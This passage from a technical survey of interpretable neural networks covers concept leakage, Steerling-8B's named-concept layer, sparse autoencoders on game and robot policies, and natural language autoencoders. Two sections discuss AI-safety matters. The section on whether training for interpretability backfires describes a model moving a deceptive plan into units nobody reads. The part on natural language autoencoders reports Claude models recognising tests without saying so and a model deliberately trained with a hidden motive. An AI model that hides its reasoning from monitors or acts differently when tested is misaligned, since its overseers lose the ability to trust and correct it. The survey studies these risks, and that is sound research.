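Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped design concept embedding models, argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage. He considers incomplete concept vocabularies normal. Taking concepts from language models does not solve the problem, because networks built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, and specialised fields may have no suitable language model. He also cites user studies in which people did not want to give up accuracy for interpretability. If both points hold, a useful network has to give the head relevant information that the named concepts lack.

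He calls leakage benign when the representation of each concept splits into two parts, a part C̄_i that an intervention overwrites and a remainder R_i that it leaves alone, and when two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold all the relevant information that the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). Here, the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts. What a concept adds to the prediction must come from the part that an intervention overwrites.

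In Pong, one number could represent whether the ball is above the paddle and another whether it is rising, so overwriting the first would leave the second intact. The code with 0.90 and 0.99 does not meet this definition, because one number holds both facts and correcting it erases one of them. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence therefore does not cover every kind of leakage, and he does not claim that it does.

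He answers the objection that leakage makes corrections ineffective by pointing to L_int, a loss that penalises wrong answers that remain after every concept is set to its true value. When trained with L_int on a bird task with 22 concepts, models with jointly trained logits, concept embedding models and bottlenecks with large side channels all responded to corrections. He suggests that training favours simple solutions, and that using the overwritten value is simpler than also storing the same fact elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. He trained a network on the bird task with no loss for the concept labels, chose 22 of its units, and applied L_int as if they were concept units. Correcting these units then improved the network's accuracy, and the units partly reflected the concepts.

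Others object that leakage makes a network uninterpretable. He replies that this claim cannot be tested because nobody has agreed on a measurable definition of interpretability. His network with 500 unnamed units did about as well as a leak-free one on the usual substitute measures, such as concept accuracy and the overlap between the largest weights. The two networks shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, close to the 4.5 shared by two leak-free networks that differed only in their random starting points. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, even a leak-free network cannot fully explain its predictions.

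He concedes that leakage can help a network learn shortcuts, but considers this a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute it.

### Where the defence falls short

The last point about explanations conflates why an answer is right with why the network gave it. If a leak-free network is missing concepts, its named values cannot explain why the right answer is right, but they do explain the network's own prediction. A Pong policy that receives only a hard value for "ball above paddle" plays badly, but a person can still trace every move to that value. People looking for faults in a policy need to know why it acted as it did, and leakage removes that explanation.

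The comparison of weights also does not test the most worrying kind of leakage, in which the named units themselves carry extra information. The network has 500 separate units for that information, so there is less need for its 22 named units to carry any. Its results show that a network can use a side channel and still give its concepts sensible weights, but not that a person can trust a named unit that carries more than its concept.

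A good response to corrections also does not prove that the units' values are accurate. In the experiment without concept labels, the units had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81. This means that, given one photograph with a concept and another without it, the unit gives the higher value to the wrong photograph about a fifth of the time. The network had learned how to respond when someone overwrote the unit, although the unit's own values remained a poor guide to the concept. Parisini and colleagues make the related point that poor results after interventions are a sure sign of leakage, but good results do not rule it out.

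Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that no property of the concept representation can guarantee that corrections will help, because their effect also depends on the head. L_int trains the head only for complete corrections, and Verghese and colleagues showed that partial ones can do harm even when the leakage is almost benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition. Partial corrections matter because a person watching a game might have time to fix only one concept.

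His central claim, that an accurate network often needs information from outside the vocabulary, is much harder to dispute. Havasi and colleagues built a network that provides this information while keeping the named units hard. They trained it with only some of the concepts and added a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. It was as accurate as a soft joint network with the same concepts, which suggests that the side channel supplied the information that the soft network had leaked. Corrections worked about as well as with the full list of concepts, except on the birds when the network had only one or two groups of concepts.

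A small extra network can also take the side channel out of the decision by estimating the unnamed values from the named ones. The head then uses these estimates instead, but loses the accuracy that the side channel had added. Espinosa Zarlenga would count this design as leaky, because he includes side channels in his definition. For someone reading the bottleneck, however, extra information is much safer in unnamed units than in units with misleading names.

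### What this means for policies

All these measurements come from classifiers, but the four causes can occur in policies as well. In Pong, the concepts are mostly quantities, which can hold more hidden information than yes-or-no concepts. A predictor could output a ball height of 130.0 in one situation and 130.3 in another. If the loss measures height as a fraction of the screen, the deviation of 0.3 pixels adds about two millionths to the squared error. Even with λ = 10, the value used in the game of tag, this barely changes the total loss. Rounding every position to a whole pixel would remove the information hidden in the fractions, and it would lose little accuracy because the game draws objects at whole pixels.

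Leakage could also undo a correction to the vocabulary. Delfosse and colleagues stopped their Pong agents from following the opponent's paddle by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. A jointly trained concept predictor that receives pixels could still see the opponent and might encode its height in the decimals of the ball's position. The agent could then follow the opponent again, even though the bottleneck would list only the ball and the agent's own paddle. This could not happen with their agents, because the positions came from the game's memory and the reward did not train the extractor. For a policy that learns its concepts from pixels, hiding the opponent on the screen would be a better test for this shortcut than reading the list of objects.

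The corrections in the game of tag provide some indirect evidence. For policies without unnamed units, corrections never lowered the win rate and raised it sharply on the real robots, so the heads evidently did not depend on extra information hidden in the predicted values, which the true values would have erased. Zabounidis and colleagues used strong supervision and a neural network as the head, which removes two of the four causes of leakage. Mild leakage could still have gone unnoticed. Near-perfect concept accuracy in the jointly trained policies of Ye and colleagues does not rule it out either.

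To measure leakage in a policy directly, researchers would need a substitute for the correct answer y. The best action according to separately learned action values would work better than the policy's own action, because an ordinary mistake in a concept value also changes the policy's action and would look like leakage. Researchers could then compare how well the true concepts alone predict that best action with how well the true and predicted concepts together predict it. This would be easy in a game, where the true concept values are available for every frame.

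## Can a language model be built around named concepts?

Steerling-8B is a language model with a layer of about 33,000 named concepts just before its output. The company Guide Labs trained it from scratch and released it in February 2026. The layer is meant to let a person trace each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes to the concepts that contributed to it. The figures below come from the company's own tests, most of them in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

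The concept bottleneck large language models of Sun and colleagues (2025), an earlier and smaller attempt, used lists of concepts made for single tasks. According to the technical report, they had ChatGPT define concepts for film reviews (SST2), customer reviews (Yelp Polarity) and news articles (AGNews). For the news articles, the concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Such a list may be enough to sort articles, but not to write code, proofs and letters. Steerling-8B has a far longer list, plus two unnamed paths for whatever the list leaves out.

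### Three parts of a hidden state

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the usual network for language models, with 32 layers. At each position in the text it computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model turns h directly into a logit for every token it could write, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

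h = k̂ + û + ε

- **Labelled concepts (k̂).** Each of 33,732 named concepts has its own vector K_i of 4,096 numbers. A small network reads h and gives each concept an activation k_i between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of all the k_i · K_i.
- **Discovered concepts (û).** Another 101,196 concepts work in the same way, but training chooses what they stand for and nobody has named them.
- **The residual (ε).** This is h − k̂ − û, or whatever the concepts fail to reproduce.

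In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active at one position.

The step from the hidden state to the logits is linear, so the logit of a token y is a sum with one term per concept. If W_y is the output layer's vector for that token, then labelled concept i contributes

k_i · (K_i · W_y)

If a concept has an activation of 0.5 and the product of its vector with W_y is 2.4, it adds 1.2 to the token's logit. Setting the activation to 0 removes exactly 1.2, which makes the token about 3.3 times less likely relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect. The residual has to keep its old value during such an edit, because recomputing it would put back what the edit removed.

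For a passage, the program adds up each concept's contributions to all the tokens. The company's example is an answer to someone who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions listed came from "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

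### Where the 33,000 names came from

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to label them automatically. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model, Mistral Small, tagged each passage with free-form phrases, producing 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, of which about 17,000 were too incoherent to keep. Mistral Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all describe content, while about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. A smaller network then learned to assign the concepts and labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text.

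The labels fit the passages only loosely. Mistral Small also rated their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The smaller network's labels averaged 2.94 on new passages, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the tags. People who rated a small sample of the earlier tags and concepts gave slightly higher scores than Mistral Small did.

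Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of passages with a given concept, without its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent words in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts 2.72 or less. The names therefore fit the labelled texts fairly well in this sample. The study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that the model's units match the names.

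### Training the split

Pretraining minimises the sum of four losses:

- **Language modelling.** The model has to fill in masked tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a block of up to 64 tokens over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right.
- **Concepts.** The activations of the labelled concepts have to match the Atlas labels.
- **Reconstruction.** The discovered concepts have to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the concepts that the labels list as present.
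- **Independence.** A penalty discourages correlation between k̂ and û. As with whitening in the game of tag, two parts can be uncorrelated and still share information.

An Atlas label covers a whole passage and does not mark the tokens that express the concept. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the passage's T tokens:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

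A unit can therefore match its label without being readable. In a 150-token passage, an activation of only 0.02 at every token gives P = 0.95. The loss is then low, but a person looking at any single token sees a concept that is almost inactive.

To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted activations with the true labels, always at first, then half the time from the middle of pretraining onward. A second, shorter phase called mid-training phases out the replacement completely, because the model won't have labels when it is in use.

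### How much passes through the labels

In the final model, the concepts account for 87.6% of the logits by the company's measure. In the release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the figure was "over 84%". Both figures combine the labelled concepts with the discovered ones:

share = (|labelled part| + |discovered part|) / (|labelled part| + |discovered part| + |residual part|)

The company gives no separate figure for the labelled concepts. If the labelled part of a logit is 6, the discovered part 1 and the residual part 1, the labelled and discovered concepts together account for 87.5% of the logit. The share is the same if the labelled part is 1 and the discovered part 6, but a person reading the names would learn much less about the decision.

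Even a small residual can decide which token the model writes, because only differences between logits matter. Suppose the concepts add 7 to the logits of both "yes" and "no", while the residual adds 1 to "yes" and subtracts 1 from "no". The concepts have a share of 87.5% for each token, yet the residual alone makes "yes" about seven times as likely as "no".

The first published design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. Its output layer received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through concepts. With the residual included, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so unless somebody edits a concept, the output layer receives everything it would have received without the concept layer. Steerling-8B is therefore a set of named concepts with two side channels rather than a strict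 bottleneck.

Guide Labs kept the residual because leaving it out made the model worse. A model with about a billion parameters scored 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, without a residual and 36% with one. Guessing would score 25%. Yet in the release post, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the small model had to learn without a residual from the start, while Steerling-8B learned with one that was partly switched off at random during training. Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that would show in free writing.

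To save memory, the company builds the vectors for all 101,196 discovered concepts from 256 shared vectors, so û is limited to a subspace of at most 256 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional space of h. In the small model, this method lowered the concepts' share from about 90% to about 80%, and the residual's share rose by the same amount.

### Performance and scaling

Guide Labs claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while the six models in the comparison average 57.8% and the strongest, OLMo 2 7B, averages 67.3%. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 44% of these after mid-training on extra mathematics, compared with 13% and 17% for the other two. Without GSM8K, both score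 one to two points higher than Steerling-8B.

These models also differ in their data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs made a better comparison with a series of smaller models, which it trained on the same data with and without the layer. In ordinary left-to-right models, the loss fell with compute C roughly as C^(−0.060) without concepts and C^(−0.070) with them. In diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The company concludes that concepts impose a small performance penalty that does not change with scale.

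The list of concepts has the same length at every size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models waste much of their capacity on this layer and have more to gain from growing, so the steeper curves do not mean that concepts help large models more. The layer's changing share also makes it hard to tell whether the remaining disadvantage is fixed. The company says the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the amounts it lists for the smaller models differ by a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used some 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models, but the company reports no model of that size trained on the same data without concepts.

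A more surprising claim is that models become easier to interpret as they grow. Among the smaller models, those trained with more compute matched the concept labels better, relied less on the residual and had less correlation between labelled and discovered concepts. Their concept vectors also fit the concepts' names better. To measure this fit, a program lists the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most, and Mistral Small rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the name. Steerling-8B scores 3.77, where 4 means that most of the tokens match. The trends are noisy, with compute explaining 50% to 73% of the variation. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that concept detection stayed level across three model sizes.

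In the large run, the correlation between labelled and discovered concepts rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when the model was trained on heavily masked text and fewer true labels. Mid-training then reduced the penalty by 19%.

### Steering

If a concept's vector represents the named concept, adding the vector to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral Small rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The last column combines the two averages and penalises a low score on either.

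| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. After mid-training, steering's combined score matched that of prompting the weaker, pretrained model. Mid-training may also have improved the response to prompts, but the company gives no figure for this.

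Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes this to the absence of such additions in the model's earlier training. The company therefore trained the model to respond to them. One loss rewards the concept's unit for becoming active when its vector is added, and another rewards words typical of the concept. Successful steering afterwards shows that this training worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the same unit does without steering.

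Steering also differs from the exact edit of a single contribution. The addition starts in an earlier layer and passes through the rest of the transformer, so the formula for contributions cannot predict its full effect.

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector can promote unrelated tokens. The vector for a concept about academic and commercial publishing raises the logits of tokens such as "ISBN" but also lowers those of unrelated ones such as "problem", so subtracting it made the model favour "problem". Guide Labs now subtracts only the contributions that raise a logit.

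### Can training for interpretability backfire?

Training a network on a measure of interpretability can improve its score without making it easier to understand. Suppose a developer finds a unit that becomes active when a model plans to deceive, and penalises that activity. Training may remove the deception, or it may move the plan to units that the developer doesn't read. Either result lowers the penalty, but in the second case the developer loses a useful warning.

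Steven Byrnes has defended using interpretability during training, but only under certain conditions. For Steerling-8B, the two conditions that seem to matter most are what the training signal rewards and which parts of the network it can change.

The concept loss rewards agreement with a label, so the unit for risk should be active when a passage is about risk. This is much safer than penalising the model for representing a topic, because hiding the topic doesn't reduce the loss. During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses change only the small network that computes the discovered concepts. They can alter how that network represents a hidden state, but not how the transformer arranges its hidden states. The transformer is less protected in mid-training, which adds an independence penalty on the residual to influence the transformer's own output.

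The objection applies more strongly to the pressure against the residual. Training can reduce the residual by moving its information into the discovered concepts, which raises the concepts' share of the logits without adding any readable names. An increase in that share, such as the one from 85.1% to 87.6% during mid-training, therefore doesn't show that the model became more readable.

One of the company's own experiments shows that a model's concept vectors can match their names poorly without any loss of ability. The company trained two small models, replacing the predicted concepts with true labels at different rates. The match between vectors and names reached about 3.7 out of 5 in the model whose rate fell to half, but stayed near 2.6 in the model whose rate fell to zero early in training. The two models did equally well on the tests of ability. Steerling-8B kept its match score of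 nearly 3.8 when the labels were withdrawn in mid-training, so names that a model has already learned seem more stable.

The linear path doesn't show whether the concepts are named correctly. The residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts would add up to the correct logit even if every concept vector consisted of random numbers. The technical report acknowledges this limitation with the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender, whose name would be incomplete even though its numerical contribution would be exact.

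The leakage measures developed for classifiers could test for such hidden information directly. Researchers could also run the finished model on its labelled concepts alone, without the other two paths, to see how much of its ability remains.

Even if the names passed such tests, they would mostly describe topics. A reader can learn from "Risk and Danger" what the answer about savings dealt with, but not why the model advised against a single stock. Any reasoning took place in the 32 layers before the split, which Guide Labs does not claim to have made transparent.

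The company hopes to go further and reward future models based on which concepts they use to make decisions. That would come much closer to penalising a thought. But a model trained to avoid a named concept could represent the same thing in its discovered concepts or in the residual, both of which feed the output layer.

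## Can features be named after training instead?

Most of the networks described so far, including Steerling-8B, learned their named features during training. The alternative is to train a network without named features, then search its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) for features and name them. This leaves the trained network unchanged, but its decisions might not depend on the features found.

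### Sparse autoencoders

A layer usually represents far more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, each αᵢ is zero or positive, and b is a constant. The list usually has several times as many directions as x has numbers, but only a few of the αᵢ are above zero for any one x. Training uses no labels and minimises

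‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The directions uᵢ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every αᵢ and doubling every uᵢ.

Unlike reconstruction alone, the penalty favors codes that separate features. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions and only the first is present, with strength 1. A code with one unit per feature has a penalty of λ. A code whose two directions lie halfway between the features needs 0.71 of each for the same reconstruction, so its penalty is 1.41λ.

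This argument holds for features that are usually absent. In Pong, both heights are present in every frame, and the penalty can be lower for a code that mixes them. With the ball at 130 and the paddle at 90, the penalty is 220λ for a code with separate heights, but only about 184λ for a code that uses their sum and difference, scaled to directions of length 1.

The features still need names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automatic method. A language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that don't, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which other texts contain the concept, and the name's score measures how well these marks agree with the feature's activity. One feature named "Byzantine Empire" responds to mentions of the empire in English, French and Spanish.

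Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In one evaluation they cite, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, classifiers that used sparse features did not outperform classifiers that used the original activations. In another, asking a language model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. They suggest this is partly because a reconstruction of the activations can only lose information. A concept bottleneck needs its concepts in advance, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts they haven't specified, such as the features of a headline that predict how many people will click on it.

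### A rule-learning agent

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent moves shapes into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. In their version, one of two rules applies:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
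| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so the first move can reveal which rule applies. In the games that Tan and colleagues show, the trained agent tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its move.

The sparse autoencoder's loss has a third term, 0.1 · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖², where z is the list of feature activations, ℓ contains the agent's logits for its possible actions, and G is a linear function that predicts ℓ from z. This term penalizes the autoencoder for dropping information that affects the agent's choice of action. An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction could drop that information, much as one for Pong can lose the ball.

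The researchers matched each concept with every feature for which the concept was present at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. They then checked how often at least one of these features was active when the concept was present. The average was 79% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets.

The groups were less precise than their members. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time on average. This can happen when features are active in the same correct cases but different incorrect ones. If two features are each active ten times, with eight correct cases in common and two separate incorrect cases each, each feature is right 80% of the time, but the group is right in only 8 of 12 cases, or 67%. Full coverage is also easier to reach with many features, and this autoencoder had thousands for an activation of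 256 numbers.

Some single features were easier to interpret. One became active at the start of a game when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing rule 2, a concept a designer might not have listed. But the researchers did not change any feature to see whether the agent's move changed, so the feature's role in the decision remains unknown.

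### Robot policies that fail

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did make such changes in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They studied OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5, three large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For OpenVLA, the sparse autoencoder represented a layer of 4,096 numbers using 16,384 features, of which 41 to 50 were active at a time.

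In earlier work on such policies, a person named each feature after looking at the episodes in which it was active. Ahmed and colleagues replaced this with a fixed rule:

1. They list the possible concepts before examining any feature. These include states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next".
2. A simulator labels every frame with the true concepts.
3. A concept qualifies as a feature's name if it is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and if the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true. If several qualify, the feature gets the one whose occurrences it covers best.
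4. The name has to meet the same thresholds on episodes that played no part in choosing it.

On four simulated tasks with π0.5, the method found valid names for 42 to 53 concepts per task. The same rule found 13 to 16 when applied to the layer's original numbers and 8 to 11 when applied to random directions. However, the 5% threshold allows a feature validly named "bowl grasped" to be inactive in most frames where the robot holds the bowl.

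The researchers then held one feature at a time at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, the arm moved as the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding other features at comparable levels had little effect.

In π0.5, strengthening a feature named for movement along +x moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction, and the share of +x steps fell from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues trace this to how π0.5 encodes decisions and do not consider the name wrong. The name predicts what the robot will do next, but a person who used the feature to correct the robot would push the arm the wrong way.

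To detect failures, a program tracks how long each named feature stays active and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers triggers an alarm. The table compares this monitor with one that uses the whole activation. Each cell gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, followed by the share of successful attempts that caused a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Whole activation | Named features |
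|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00; 2% | 1.00; 3% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91; 7% | 0.89; 5% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92; 7% | 0.92; 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60; 4% | 0.58; 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63; 3% | 0.72; 2% |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988; 6% | 0.991; 3% |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74; 13% | 0.70; 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61; 13% | 0.60; 0% |

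Restricting the monitor to named features therefore reduced its performance little or not at all. The real-robot results are too uncertain to rule out chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure.

Explaining failures worked much less well. The weighted sum shows which concepts triggered the alarm, and a language model turns them into a short note. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the language model can write that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and in 3 of 8 on the real robot's stove task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which covers too few phases of a task to tell some failures apart.

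### Policies that learn their own concept layer

A network can also learn a concept layer without labels and decide through it, with the concepts named after training. *Prism* starts with an ordinary agent trained to play Go on a 7 × 7 board. It freezes the part of the agent that turns each board position into 128 numbers, then uses those numbers to group similar positions into 64 clusters. A new policy learns to play using only the current position's cluster number, which carries at most six bits of information.

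Cluster C16 contains 15.4% of the positions. When random legal moves replaced the policy's choices in those positions, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. The same test on the most common cluster, which contains 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Random play evidently does much more harm in C16, but the test doesn't show what the positions in C16 have in common.

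In another test, replacing the cluster number with a different one changed the move 69.4% of the time. *Prism* presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's decisions. The design already ensures this, because the cluster number is the only information the policy has about the position. The percentage measures how often two clusters lead to different moves, not whether the clusters make sense to a person.

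*Prism* leaves verbal descriptions to future work, and any names would apply only to the run they were given for. Repeating the clustering from different random starts gave groupings with an average similarity of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. A more lenient measure gave 0.59, so the groupings share some structure, but a new run may not produce anything that matches C16.

The high win rates are weak evidence that 64 clusters capture good Go strategy. One policy in the experiments produced the same output for every position and still beat GnuGo 97% of the time. The method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the clusters did not record which way the ball was moving. The policy that received only cluster numbers earned 0.3 points per life, the same as random play, while an ordinary agent earned 15.1.

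*Escaping Local Views* does label its concepts, but only after training. Its agents fight as a team in the game StarCraft, and each calculates the values of its actions from a set of learned slots. A slot has the same form as a concept in a concept embedding model, a mixture of two vectors, but no label fixes its meaning. A decoder learns to rebuild the agent's observation from the slots, and the labels come from this decoder:

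G_ij = ‖∂(rebuilt feature j) / ∂(slot i)‖₁

G_ij measures how strongly a small change in slot i affects the rebuilt version of feature j, such as the state of a particular enemy. A program then assigns each feature to a different slot so that the sum of the chosen G_ij is as large as possible.

This procedure labels every slot, whether or not the slot has a clear meaning. Suppose slot 1 affects enemy A by 0.6 and enemy B by 0.5, while slot 2 affects them by 0.5 and 0.6. The program would label slot 1 "enemy A" and slot 2 "enemy B", although each slot describes both enemies almost equally. The published example looks cleaner than this. Even so, the labels describe what the decoder gets from a slot, and the part that chooses actions may use something else. The labels can also only name items in the observation, so no slot could be labeled "preparing to retreat", for example.

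The agents performed as well as or better than those of the other methods tested. Part of this performance came from an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, since scores on one difficult map dropped sharply without it. Scores on that map also dropped sharply with only eight slots.

### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of numbers in the middle of the autoencoder with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic for the company's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It uses two more copies of the language model being studied. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

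Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and writes what a language model might be attending to at the end of it. The describing model learns to produce this summary from the activation at that point, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activation from the summary. Without this stage, some runs ended in garbled text.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The describing model writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. The rebuilding model trains on the same descriptions.

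The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour.

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

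The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked indirectly by rewriting test questions to look more realistic. The signs then became less frequent or stayed about the same.

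In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude began a rhyme about a rabbit, the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

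Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several limits of this method. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. The describing model may also report its own inferences, which the activation does not contain. Some information may be impossible to put into words. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

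### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can contain enough if the model that rebuilds the activation has learned which activations usually go with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the same possibility for single claims, where the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

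*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The original text gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell, while the description contained "Gellell" and "Ellzell". Both are wrong, but they resemble the real name and may well have helped the rebuilding model.

Lek and colleagues tested four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The original text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. These figures do not measure errors about the model's thinking, because a claim about what the model plans to write next may be true without support in the text. Another language model could still use the descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time, so a description can be very informative even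 when most of its claims fail a check against the text.

When the researchers trained three autoencoders of their own, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. The studies used different models and judged claims differently, which may explain the disagreement, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

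The reward can also ignore true information. All activations are scaled to length 1, so if μ(z) is the average of the activations that could have produced description z, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The true description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues propose a reward based on removing noise from the activation, which does credit such information. This reward slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but they acknowledge that it can still favor such claims.

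Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared descriptions using one released autoencoder. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of other activations. But it led to a better reconstruction than a copy with one claim made false only 60% of the time, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this result could be chance. The test treats the original description as true, but it may also contain false claims, which could have obscured the difference.

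Reassuringly, the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, including their false claims, rather than in a private code between the two models like the one in Cunningham's experiment with random bits. Rewording a description hardly affected reconstruction in Denamganaï's test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they translated descriptions into French.

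### Naming before or after training

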